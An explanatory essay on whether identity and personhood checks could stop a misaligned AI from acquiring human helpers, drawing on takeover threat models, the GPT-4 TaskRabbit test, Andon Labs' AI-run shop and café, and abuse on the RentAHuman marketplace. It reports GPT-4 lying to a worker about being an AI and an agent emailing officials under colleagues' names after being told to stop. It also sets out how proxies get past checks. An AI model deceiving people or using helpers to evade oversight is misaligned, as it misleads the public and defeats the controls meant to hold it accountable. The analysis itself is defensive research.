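# Proof of personhood and identity checks against misaligned AI acquiring human helpers

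## What identity checks test and why an AI might want human helpers

Proof of personhood is a method of showing that an online account belongs to a human being, usually one who has not already registered. Websites use it alongside two older kinds of check. Bot detection uses tests and behavioural signals to tell automated visitors from people, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks, exchanges and some other firms to establish who their customers are. Companies and governments built most of these checks against spam, fraud and money laundering. People who study the risks of AI also want to use them against misaligned AIs, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such an AI has no passport or face of its own, so an identity check might keep it away from money, services and dangerous goods.

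The obvious way for an AI to get around such a check is to use a human helper, who passes every test of humanness. A human helper is anyone who does something for an AI, whether they are paid, deceived, sympathetic or renting out their identity. How much this matters depends on whether a misaligned AI would need helpers and on what each check tests.

### Why an AI might need people

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the concern that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans, meaning that they would seek it as a means to other goals. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI might pursue them even if it didn't value them for their own sake.

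A program in a data centre can write, trade and break into other computers on its own, but it can't carry a box across town. Because the law treats it as property, it also can't be a party to a lease or hold a bank account in its own name. A human helper can do all of these things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, observes that an agent can buy physical presence, social influence and access that depends on identity, and so get past the technical limits of the system it runs on. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal study, explains that an agent can drive cars, move objects and even use a sense of smell through the people it hires, without waiting for advanced robots. Krook's example for smell is a worker who checks whether food has gone off before delivering it. The agent does need a means of payment, which in Krook's account comes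 from its user.

Holden Karnofsky develops the argument furthest, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks how AI systems about as capable as people, but no more so, could defeat humanity if they tried. On his figures, training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second, so the computers that trained it could run some 300 million copies for a year each. People could switch off the servers running these copies, so the AIs would need property and machines that are safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". To get one, they might recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. They might give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire premises.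 Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond, because the headquarters would officially be human property.

His other scenario involves far fewer AIs and bears more directly on identity checks. Suppose people keep human-level AI scarce. One system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies, and begins to earn money and rent computing power. From outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers to run trading strategies, and every customer in the server company's records could be a real person with real documents.

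The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes passing a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check, the kind used when opening a bank account, among its test tasks because this ability would be crucial for a rogue agent seeking access to traditional finance. An AI that cannot pass the check itself can look for a person to do it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, advocates "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving central authorities more power. His *d/acc* (2025) lists three ways an AI might take over the world and pairs each with a defence: cyber-defence against hacking, bio-defence against an engineered plague, and "info-defence" against persuasion. The list does not include hiring people, and tools against persuasion might protect those whom an AI would otherwise persuade or deceive, but someone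 who runs errands for money only needs to be paid. Buterin also does not treat identity checks as an obvious remedy. He names KYC, along with surveillance, among the harmful side effects that AI liability rules could have, but he regards cryptographic proofs in government ID, which let a holder prove one fact and hide the rest, as progress.

### Reasons to doubt it

A capable AI may need very few helpers. Karnofsky concedes this in the footnotes to the Cold Takes essay, where he notes that renting server time doesn't generally require showing up in person, and that an AI could impersonate a customer, sign an agreement digitally and send the money itself. AI systems can already pass some identity checks without human help, and there is little reason to expect the number of such checks to fall.

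A more basic doubt is that an AI people already trust would have little need to recruit helpers under a false identity. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes what he considers the most likely path to catastrophe. Before anything goes wrong, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, design robots, write most code and manage most investment firms. People have therefore already given them physical capabilities and the authority to act. The same issue arose in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by that year and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argued that defences would improve along with the attacker, and that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI from attacking. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario,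 replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the first superintelligence is misaligned but trusted by both its developer and the US government, it is both more capable than its opponents and better placed.

A narrower claim still seems right. Helpers matter most to an AI that people do not trust and that has moderate abilities and no standing in the world, such as one that has escaped its developer's control or works without its user's knowledge. Identity checks hinder that kind of AI but hardly matter to the systems in Christiano's talk.

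Robots could also take over the physical work. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he expects physical embodiment to be a main bottleneck on general AI's influence once it exists inside data centres. But human bodies are worth more to an AI while robots are scarce, and in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson expected delays of several years in rolling out physical infrastructure. Even when robots can do the physical work, they can't sign a lease as a legal person.

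Helpers also put the scheme at risk, because any of them may go to the police, boast, panic or ask for more money. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a one per cent chance of giving the scheme away, independently of the others. The scheme would then stay secret about 90 per cent of the time with ten helpers, and about 37 per cent of the time with a hundred (0.99 to the power of 100).

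An AI could improve these odds by using fewer people or by telling each of them less. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind of a heist film, who gives the crew instructions on a need-to-know basis and is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. Workers who believe the job is ordinary wouldn't know there was anything to confess. But splitting a plan into innocent-looking tasks probably takes more workers, messages and payments, which leave records. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky also expects some warning signs before any AI takeover. He doubts that people could act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions tend to move quickly from quiet to open fighting.

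### Four kinds of helper

What a checker can learn by questioning a helper depends on what the helper knows and why the helper goes along.

A paid and aware helper knows that the job is wrong, or at least that it serves someone who wants to stay hidden, but does it for the money and lies when questioned. A paid and deceived helper thinks the job is legitimate and answers truthfully, but the answers are of little use because the helper knows only the cover story. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of one online marketplace, notes that workers there cannot tell a human employer from an automated one, and that some may be accessories to fraud without knowing it. Krook explains that, under the innocent agent principle, a worker's criminal liability is likely to depend on what the worker knew.

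A sympathiser helps because they want the AI to succeed or have grown attached to it. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a scenario from a paper tied to the UK's AI Safety Summit, in which "AI sympathizers" give a system the goal of self-preservation and it then breaks free of its restraints. In at least one real case, a chatbot has encouraged a serious crime. Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man in England, told a companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It replied that this was "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case is better evidence that a chatbot can influence someone than that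 it can recruit them.

Someone who rents out their identity may not do any tasks. They supply a name, a document, a face for the camera or a bank account, and someone else does the rest. A familiar example from ordinary crime is the money mule, whose bank account other people use to move money.

Helpers can move from one kind to another, as when a deceived worker grows suspicious but keeps taking the pay. Karnofsky includes blackmail among the methods of recruitment, but blackmailed helpers don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. They lie to the checker much as paid helpers do, but have a stronger motive to get out of the arrangement.

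Any of these people can be a human proxy, a helper who passes a check in place of the party that wants what the check protects. That party is the hidden principal, a human or AI that instructs the proxy and that the checker does not see.

### Five questions a checker can ask

"Identity check" is a loose name for several different tests. A checker, who may be a website operator, a bank or a clerk at a counter, can ask:

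1. Is this a human?
2. Is this human already registered?
3. Which human is it?
4. Who answers for the act?
5. What is the act for?

Bot detection tries to establish whether a visitor is human. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta recounts how websites moved from puzzles of distorted text (CAPTCHAs) to a checkbox that quietly scored mouse movements, and then to systems that grade visitors' behaviour without their knowing they are being tested. These systems don't need to establish anyone's name.

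Identity checks test for earlier registration because of the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by opening many accounts. Someone with a thousand accounts can swing an online vote or flood a product with reviews. Each account may look human, but the site counts one person a thousand times. Sites have tried to limit accounts by tying each one to something harder to create than an email address, such as a phone number. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that an issuer gives to each person at most once. It lets a site check whether the holder is human and has registered before, without revealing anything else.

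Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish which person it is dealing with. A bank typically takes a name and a date of birth, compares them with an official document, and checks that the document belongs to the person presenting it. A careful bank also finds out whether the customer is acting for somebody else and what the account is for, but those answers depend much more on the customer's honesty than the document does.

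A name does not establish who is responsible for an act, since the named person may be a proxy. DiResta uses "attribution collapse" to describe situations where nobody can tell whether an AI agent is posing as a person, acting on a person's behalf or substituting its own judgement for a person's. In one case, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular charting program. When Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post calling him weak and insecure. Its human operator stayed hidden and never had to take responsibility. Adler and colleagues hope to reduce several kinds of deception, including agents misrepresenting whose goals they serve. One way to reduce this kind would be a signed statement from an accountable person who authorised the agent.

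End-use screening checks what a buyer intends to do with a good, whoever the buyer is. A supplier of hazardous chemicals, for instance, might ask what a customer plans to make.

### A courier collects a parcel

Suppose a misaligned AI is trying to get a parcel from a depot. It books a courier through a delivery app, pays the usual fee and gives an address. The courier doesn't know that the customer is software and has no particular reason to suspect it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that algorithms already assign and sequence people's work in ride-hailing and logistics, and cites a prediction by Davidson and Hadshar that "AI-directed human labour" will increase.

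The clerk at the depot confirms that the courier is human and has only one account with the delivery company. The clerk also checks the courier's identity against a driving licence, and the face, name and booking all match. These findings are all true, and a better scanner or a cryptographic credential would only make the clerk more certain of them. The clerk would still learn nothing about the AI the courier is helping.

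If the clerk asks who is responsible for the collection, the courier can truthfully say that a customer of the app is. The clerk or the delivery company can then look into that customer. They may find a person who placed the order and takes responsibility for it, or an account with nobody behind it, which is itself a warning sign. They may also find someone who has rented out their identity and will claim the order, in which case the AI stays hidden for one more step of the inquiry.

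The courier truly doesn't know what the parcel is for, so the clerk has to check its contents and ask whoever ordered it. If it holds running shoes, the purpose doesn't matter. If it holds something that could hurt a lot of people, a missing or implausible explanation is a reason to withhold it, and that reason is just as good if the hidden principal is a criminal or a foreign state. So only the questions about responsibility and purpose can expose the AI behind the order, and a prepared liar can answer both, as a courier who was in on the scheme would.

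A courier who has rented out the app account is easier to catch, because an ordinary identity check can show that the person at the counter is not the person in the photograph.

Checks that an honest courier passes still hinder the AI. Adler and colleagues point out that reliance on human labour has limited the scale and quality of online deception. If a site admits only humans, and each only once, an AI that wants a thousand accounts there has to find a thousand people, pay or persuade them, and risk one of them exposing the scheme. To get one parcel, it needs only one courier. Checks that a person is human and hasn't already registered therefore seem likely to do much more against schemes that need many people than against a single errand.

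Questions about responsibility and purpose mostly burden honest people. Couriers, assistants, lawyers and adult children routinely collect things for others, and a depot that treated them all as suspects would soon have long queues. Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. DiResta gives the example of an activist under an authoritarian government. Checkers can probably press these questions only where the goods or sums involved are dangerous enough to justify the burden.

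## AI agents that recruited people in tests and experiments

AI agents have dealt with real workers since at least 2023. The best-known case comes from safety tests of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March of that year. Before the release, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. One exercise required getting past a CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, an app for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

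People did most of the hiring in this test, although the story spread as one about an AI that had hired and fooled a person by itself. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and supplied the account. GPT-4 couldn't operate a web browser in the test, so a researcher also carried its messages to the site and back. GPT-4 itself came up with the lie, which nobody had told it to tell. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published alongside the model, reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources on its own. The episode is decent evidence that a 2023 model could keep a suspicious helper cooperating for one small task, but very little evidence that the model could have found that helper.

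No check malfunctioned. A CAPTCHA tests whether a human is solving the puzzle, and a human did solve it. Anyone who had looked into the TaskRabbit account would have found a real person accountable for it.

### A shop in San Francisco

By 2026, agents could do much of what the researchers had done for GPT-4. The fullest record of this comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how they fail. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased a shop for three years and put Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and its task was to run the shop at a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, named Andon Market, opened in April.

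Luna advertised the jobs on the job site Indeed and interviewed the applicants itself. It held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, according to Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*, which relays a newsletter's account. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Luna first hired two full-time workers, as Fortune (2026) also reports. By August it had hired three people in all, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

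Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that disclosing this in a job advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is an ordinary commercial motive, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Luna had goals beyond running the shop. But any agent that has to fill a job has the same reason not to disclose that it is an AI, and a misaligned AI would have others. Luna behaved better than GPT-4, which lied when the worker asked, but disclosure on request only protects applicants who think to ask. A switched-off camera gives them little reason to suspect an AI, because many human interviewers also keep theirs off.

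Identity checks in hiring mostly apply to workers. An American employer has to verify a new worker's identity and right to work, but the applicant has no comparable way to verify the interviewer. If Indeed had investigated the advertiser, it would have found a real company that wanted shop staff, and anyone at Andon Labs could have provided proof of personhood. Neither check would have shown applicants that software was about to interview them, which they could have learned only from a disclosure.

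Luna had more trouble finding the right person for a physical job than finding a willing one. When it wanted the shopfront painted, it picked a painter in Afghanistan. The Next Web guessed that Luna had trouble with a location menu on Yelp, the review site, and got stuck near the letter A. Mistakes like this limit an agent that needs someone to work in a particular place, but a somewhat better model would stop making them.

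Managing the workers was harder still. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it after issuing warnings and arranging extra training. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) draws on Andon Labs' own blog post to report that the late arrivals left the shop closed for hours. The employee also once asked to buy snacks with the company card, and bought them even after Luna withdrew its permission. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" to keep the employee from leaving the shop unattended.

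Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and then judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna then hurried to find a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

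Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". A helper can fail an AI without exposing it, by turning up late, spending the money on something else or not doing the job. Luna had security cameras, a payroll system and a company that could dismiss people for it. An AI in hiding would have none of these, and could hardly sue a helper who took the money and vanished. It might pay only on delivery or threaten people, but both methods create more contact with people who might talk. However, engineers can fix failings such as forgetting a staff handbook, so AIs may not remain bad managers.

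### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then repeated the experiment in Stockholm, where it rented a space and "gave it to an AI named Mona" to run as a café, according to lukaspetersson's *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. In late April, Mona was running on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that in the first weeks Mona read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, turned down candidates who seemed underqualified for specialty coffee, and scheduled interviews. It hired two baristas and managed them around the clock over the workplace messaging service Slack. Fortune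 reports that the agent screened the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offers without human help.

The baristas soon had to correct their manager, Mona. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also missed its main supplier's deadlines five times, and one resulting emergency delivery came at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off. The staff displayed the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. The staff could joke about these purchases in an open experiment, but people helping an AI that was trying to stay hidden would notice the same kind of oddity, and some would presumably start asking who they were working for.

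Mona wrote to officials in the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under a different colleague's name. Of everything that happened in the two shops, this comes closest to the behaviour that worries people about misaligned AI, because Mona pursued an assigned goal by a method it had been told not to use. Mona may have lost track of the instruction rather than defied it, much as Luna lost track of a handbook it had written itself, though the officials would have been misled in either case.

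Mona did not have to defeat any identity check, because anyone can type any name at the bottom of an email. Sweden has a much stronger check called BankID, an electronic ID that banks issue to their customers and that Swedes use to sign in to many public and private services. If the department had accepted only messages signed with BankID, Mona would have needed a colleague's cooperation to use their name. But a willing colleague could have signed and sent exactly the same text. Strong identification therefore protects well against an AI that uses people's identities without their consent, but much less well when those people agree to help.

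*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police website that did not ask for BankID. Mona had never seen the street but attached a sketch of it, and the police sent the application back for revision. An official caught the problem by looking at the sketch, and would have caught it just as easily if a barista had logged in and submitted the sketch.

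Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that the experiment affected people who had not agreed to take part, including the police officers who handled the sketch and the suppliers who received repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona wanted to undo an order. He thinks human operators should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects other people. That rule would probably have stopped the emails to the licensing department as well. But it would also remove much of the independence that Andon Labs set out to study, and it depends on an operator who wants to supervise the agent, which an escaped AI would not have.

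### What people supplied

Andon Labs, a legal entity, backed both agents, and it signed the leases and provided the money in San Francisco. It also legally employs the staff in both cities and guarantees their pay, so that, in its words, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

The company also kept some control over spending. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna told a reporter that a member of the lab's staff handles certain approvals, and that it takes large capital expenditures and policy changes to a "board" at Andon Labs. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, Luna claims to have ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed deals with artists and changed staff schedules without prior approval. Luna also lists a bank account among its tools, and says it can't create accounts on discussion sites such as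 Hacker News, even with permission. A language model's description of its own set-up is not very reliable evidence. In the Sherwood interview, for example, Luna had to apologise because its voice system had promised to return the reporter's call, which it had no means of doing. But Luna's general account matches what the company and journalists report.

The lease, the employment contracts and the bank account each required a legal person, and Andon Labs supplied one from the start, so neither agent had to look for one. Identity checks therefore held only in the sense that a legal person was required. The experiments show that an agent can recruit staff when a company backs it, but not whether it could have recruited somebody to act as its legal person.

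If Luna had begun with only the $100,000, it could still have advertised for a shop manager, held the same short calls, and asked the successful applicant to register a company and sign the lease. The applicant would have passed every identity check. The landlord might still have asked where the money came from, and a cautious applicant might have refused to take on a three-year debt for an employer nobody had met. These obstacles come from questions about responsibility and purpose, and from the applicant's judgment, rather than from identity checks. They mostly disappear for smaller jobs, especially on marketplaces such as RentAHuman, which let software hire people directly.

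Money may be a more serious limit for now. The Stockholm café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. By November it was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Andon Market had not made a profit by August either, although Andon Labs says it never expected one. Neither agent earned enough to pay its workers for long. An AI that made its money by trading or theft would not face the same limit, so the shops are poor evidence about what a misaligned AI could afford.

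### Fake accounts in place of helpers

An AI that wants to influence people can also invent helpers instead of hiring them. For example, an agent could submit malicious code to a software project, then create several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

The maintainer in this example is a potential helper. An outsider can write malicious code but usually needs someone with authority over the project to accept it, and a maintainer who gave in to the pressure would accept it without knowing its purpose. The fake accounts amount to a small Sybil attack, which limits on accounts per person are meant to stop. If the site required a separate personhood credential for each account, the agent would have none of its own. With one borrowed from a willing person, it could open only one account, and its posts would look like one person's opinion.

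The same limit would not affect Luna's shop workers or Mona's baristas, because each of them was one person with one identity. If the agent in the example paid five programmers to write to the maintainer, each from a long-standing account, all five would pass too. A limit on accounts therefore pushes an AI away from using duplicate accounts, which costs almost nothing, and towards hiring people, which Luna and Mona managed only with a good deal of human support.

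A limit of one account per person would not have hindered the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh for rejecting its code, because it acted under one name. The limit would not have made the code safer either, and a maintainer would have to review it just as carefully if it came from a verified human.

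## RentAHuman, a marketplace where software hires people

Luna and Mona recruited through ordinary job sites, with a company to sign contracts and pay wages. RentAHuman lets software hire people for single tasks with much less support. An agent there doesn't need a researcher to supply an account and carry its messages, as GPT-4 did. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built the site in a day and a half by having AI write the code (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). He and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026.

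### From a posted task to a payment

An agent first needs an account. According to the set-up instructions for RentAHuman's own connector, an agent can either register itself or use a pairing code that links it to a human operator, so the link to a person is optional. The agent also gets an ID derived from a cryptographic key. The ID can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but it doesn't show who the holder is. Other companies have built on the same system. Sazabi, for example, asks its customers for a RentAHuman account and a secret key. Its agent can then search for workers, post tasks, pay for them and release the money.

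The agent can search profiles by place, skill and hourly rate. It can then message someone directly or post a task (a "bounty") that anyone can apply for. The listing gives the pay, the number of workers wanted and the proof the requester will accept. On its homepage, RentAHuman tells requesters to "check profile verification" before they choose a worker, or to let their AI agent choose. Becher reports that workers pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. The homepage doesn't describe a similar way for workers to check requesters.

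RentAHuman also checks where workers live. An Iranian lawyer learned while registering that paid tasks were not available in Iran, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The site cited no particular law.

After doing the job, the worker uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location data. The requester has already paid into escrow, where the site holds the money until the requester approves the proof. Requesters can pay by card or in USDC, a digital token designed to keep the value of one US dollar, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*. A card payment can at least be traced to a bank that has checked the cardholder's identity, although the cardholder may be lending the card to someone else. A worker who is paid into a bank account has usually passed a bank's identity check too.

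### What people and programs posted

On 20 February, less than three weeks after the launch, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded the 303 tasks then publicly visible. Their study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, sorts the tasks by how they reached the site. Ordinary web pages accounted for 204, and programmatic channels (connections built for software) for the other 99. Of those 99, 52 used an API key, a kind of password for programs, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Yet the site's data listed the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 programmatic ones.

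However, a programmatic post doesn't necessarily come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short script that posts tasks from a spreadsheet, or tell a chatbot exactly what to post. The count can also miss agents that operate a web browser, because they look like ordinary visitors. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account used three names, including "Claude", to post 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another poster told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is much more likely to make than a person. These signs are good evidence that software did the posting, but they don't show who chose the goal.

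A few listings read as if an agent wrote them. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Another, called Clawdia, wanted someone to meet a person at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A person could have written either listing as a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar report directly observing malicious human operators, but they describe agents with misaligned goals as only "partially observed".

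They found six kinds of abuse:

- Twelve tasks involved reconnaissance, such as taking photographs with location data attached.
- Eight sought accounts that workers would open for somebody else. One of these offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.
- Five asked workers to join cryptocurrency exchanges or other financial platforms through a referral link and pass the KYC check, for $3 to $5.
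- Five bought followers or comments on social media.
- Four sought someone to impersonate another person professionally. In the most explicit case, a software engineer would attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's profile.
- One asked for help with one-time login codes.

The median price across all the tasks was $25 per worker. The study's abstract gives this figure for the abusive tasks, but their prices ranged from a median of $1 for social media work to $60 an hour for impersonation.

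The request for login codes drew 79 applications, a listing related to the impersonation job drew 72, and the offer for financial accounts drew 35. Applying takes almost no effort, and some applicants may not have understood what they were volunteering for. Even so, these numbers suggest that an AI would have little trouble finding candidates for work that looks dishonest.

Some of the study's totals disagree. The six classes of abuse add up to 35 tasks, but the test of screening rules includes 51. Abuse was common on either count, at 12 or 17 per cent of tasks. The number of applications also differs, at 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. Earlier researchers cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found a higher rate of abuse, roughly 30 per cent, on Freelancer.com, a conventional site for hiring freelancers. RentAHuman's customers were therefore not unusually dishonest. The site was new in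 letting a program do the recruiting from start to finish.

### Workers prove who they are

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later examined what listings demand from workers, using 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements, offers of services and posts that asked for no human action left 779. Two people read each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 779, 48.5 per cent required the worker to do something in the physical world, 37.1 per cent asked for a photo as proof, and 24.4 per cent required the worker to use or verify an outside account.

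Identity proof appeared in 30.9 per cent. The study's category includes anything that identifies the individual worker, not just a passport or driving licence. It also combines cases where identification was proof that the job was done, a condition for getting the job, or the job itself. The figure is therefore best read as how often workers had to reveal who they were.

By this time some requesters were labelled as agents or bots. YeckehZaare compared 72 of their listings with 676 labelled as human. At least one of three demands (physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring) appeared in 75.0 per cent of the agent listings and 55.3 per cent of the human ones. A difference is plausible, since software has reason to hire people mainly for what it can't do itself, but YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and presents the result as a hypothesis. The 72 listings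 came from only 20 display names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork, all of which made at least one of the demands. Without the fieldwork, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Nobody had verified the labels, so a person could have posted an "agent" listing.

The checks on RentAHuman therefore apply mostly to workers. A worker may have to reveal a name, a location and an account, and then photograph the finished job, while a requester needs an account and money, and can change its display name between tasks.

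Stronger proof of personhood for workers would not fix this, and might help a misaligned AI. A marketplace that guaranteed every worker was a distinct, real person would protect the AI from fake profiles and from cheats who return under new names.

Checking requesters would hinder the AI more. If RentAHuman asked each requester for a personhood credential, an AI would have to find someone willing to open an account for it. It could then hire any number of workers through that account, so it would need only one extra helper. Investigators would at least have someone to question, though the law has not settled who the contracting party is when an agent does the hiring.

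### Screening the task instead of the person

Bot detection is little use on a site that invites bots. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that the requests are properly authorised, so a web traffic filter would not catch a harmful task, and only the task's text reveals the problem. They therefore wrote seven simple rules for screening task descriptions. Five flag wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords, getting past login codes, keeping an impersonation confidential or following social media pages. Another flags posters who move the conversation or the payment off the site, and the last flags listings for many workers at very low pay.

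The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and all but one of those were abusive. Such rules would be inexpensive to run, but Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the site screened tasks at all. Listings that openly asked for up to 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the poster wanted.

The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading the same 303 tasks they used to test them. After the rules caught two borderline tasks, they also reviewed both again and counted them as abusive. They acknowledge that a careful poster could avoid the rules by rewording a request or splitting a large listing into small ones.

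In YeckehZaare's study, handwritten keyword rules found only 10.4 per cent of the listings on this site that human readers judged to require identity proof. The two results don't contradict each other, because openly fraudulent requests are easier to spot than a demand for identification buried in the instructions. But an AI that writes fluently could presumably bury a dishonest request just as well. A language model that read every listing would catch more than keywords do, but it would cost money and raise some false alarms.

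Some harmful tasks also have harmless descriptions. Seven of the reconnaissance tasks asked workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a program. In one case the worker only had to confirm the opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar count these tasks as abuse because they could serve an attacker, but the poster may have been testing a service that keeps business listings up to date, and a reader can't tell which from the task's text. JURIST describes a more worrying case, in which someone uses an agent to learn a person's daily movements by asking several strangers for one ordinary fact each. A reviewer who read these listings one at a time would have no reason to stop any of them.

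Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend measures that depend less on wording. The site could limit how quickly an account can post, require human approval for tasks above a risk threshold, and tell workers whether a task came through the website or from a program. Telling workers the source would have given those on the 99 programmatic tasks a reason to ask who was hiring them, but it would not identify a person who copied an AI's instructions into the web page by hand.

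### How much hiring took place

In its first weeks the site seems to have produced very little work. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, because one listing could ask hundreds of people to do the same thing. Mehta and Deshkumar report 295 filled places, about 2.4 per cent, in the text of their study, but a table gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that requesters often get the work done at the application stage and then close the listing, though the records would look the same if requesters had lost interest.

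Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. A company that wanted publicity was behind the agent.

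The harshest account of RentAHuman is Eva Wolfangel's investigation for the German newspaper Die Zeit, summarised in *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, found that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. Of the 500,000 profiles he downloaded in February, more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Helm contacted hundreds of users, some of whom had paid for verification, and none had ever received a job. Wolfangel spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three admitted approaching the bot themselves, and they had made their deals in private messages on X.

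The founders did not answer Die Zeit's questions. Becher reported in March that, according to Tani, workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is hard to reconcile with a counter showing zero bookings, unless the counter covered only some kinds of hiring or didn't work. The filled places in Mehta and Deshkumar's data suggest that there were some bookings. Their snapshot shows far fewer than 5,500, though it leaves out hidden and deleted tasks.

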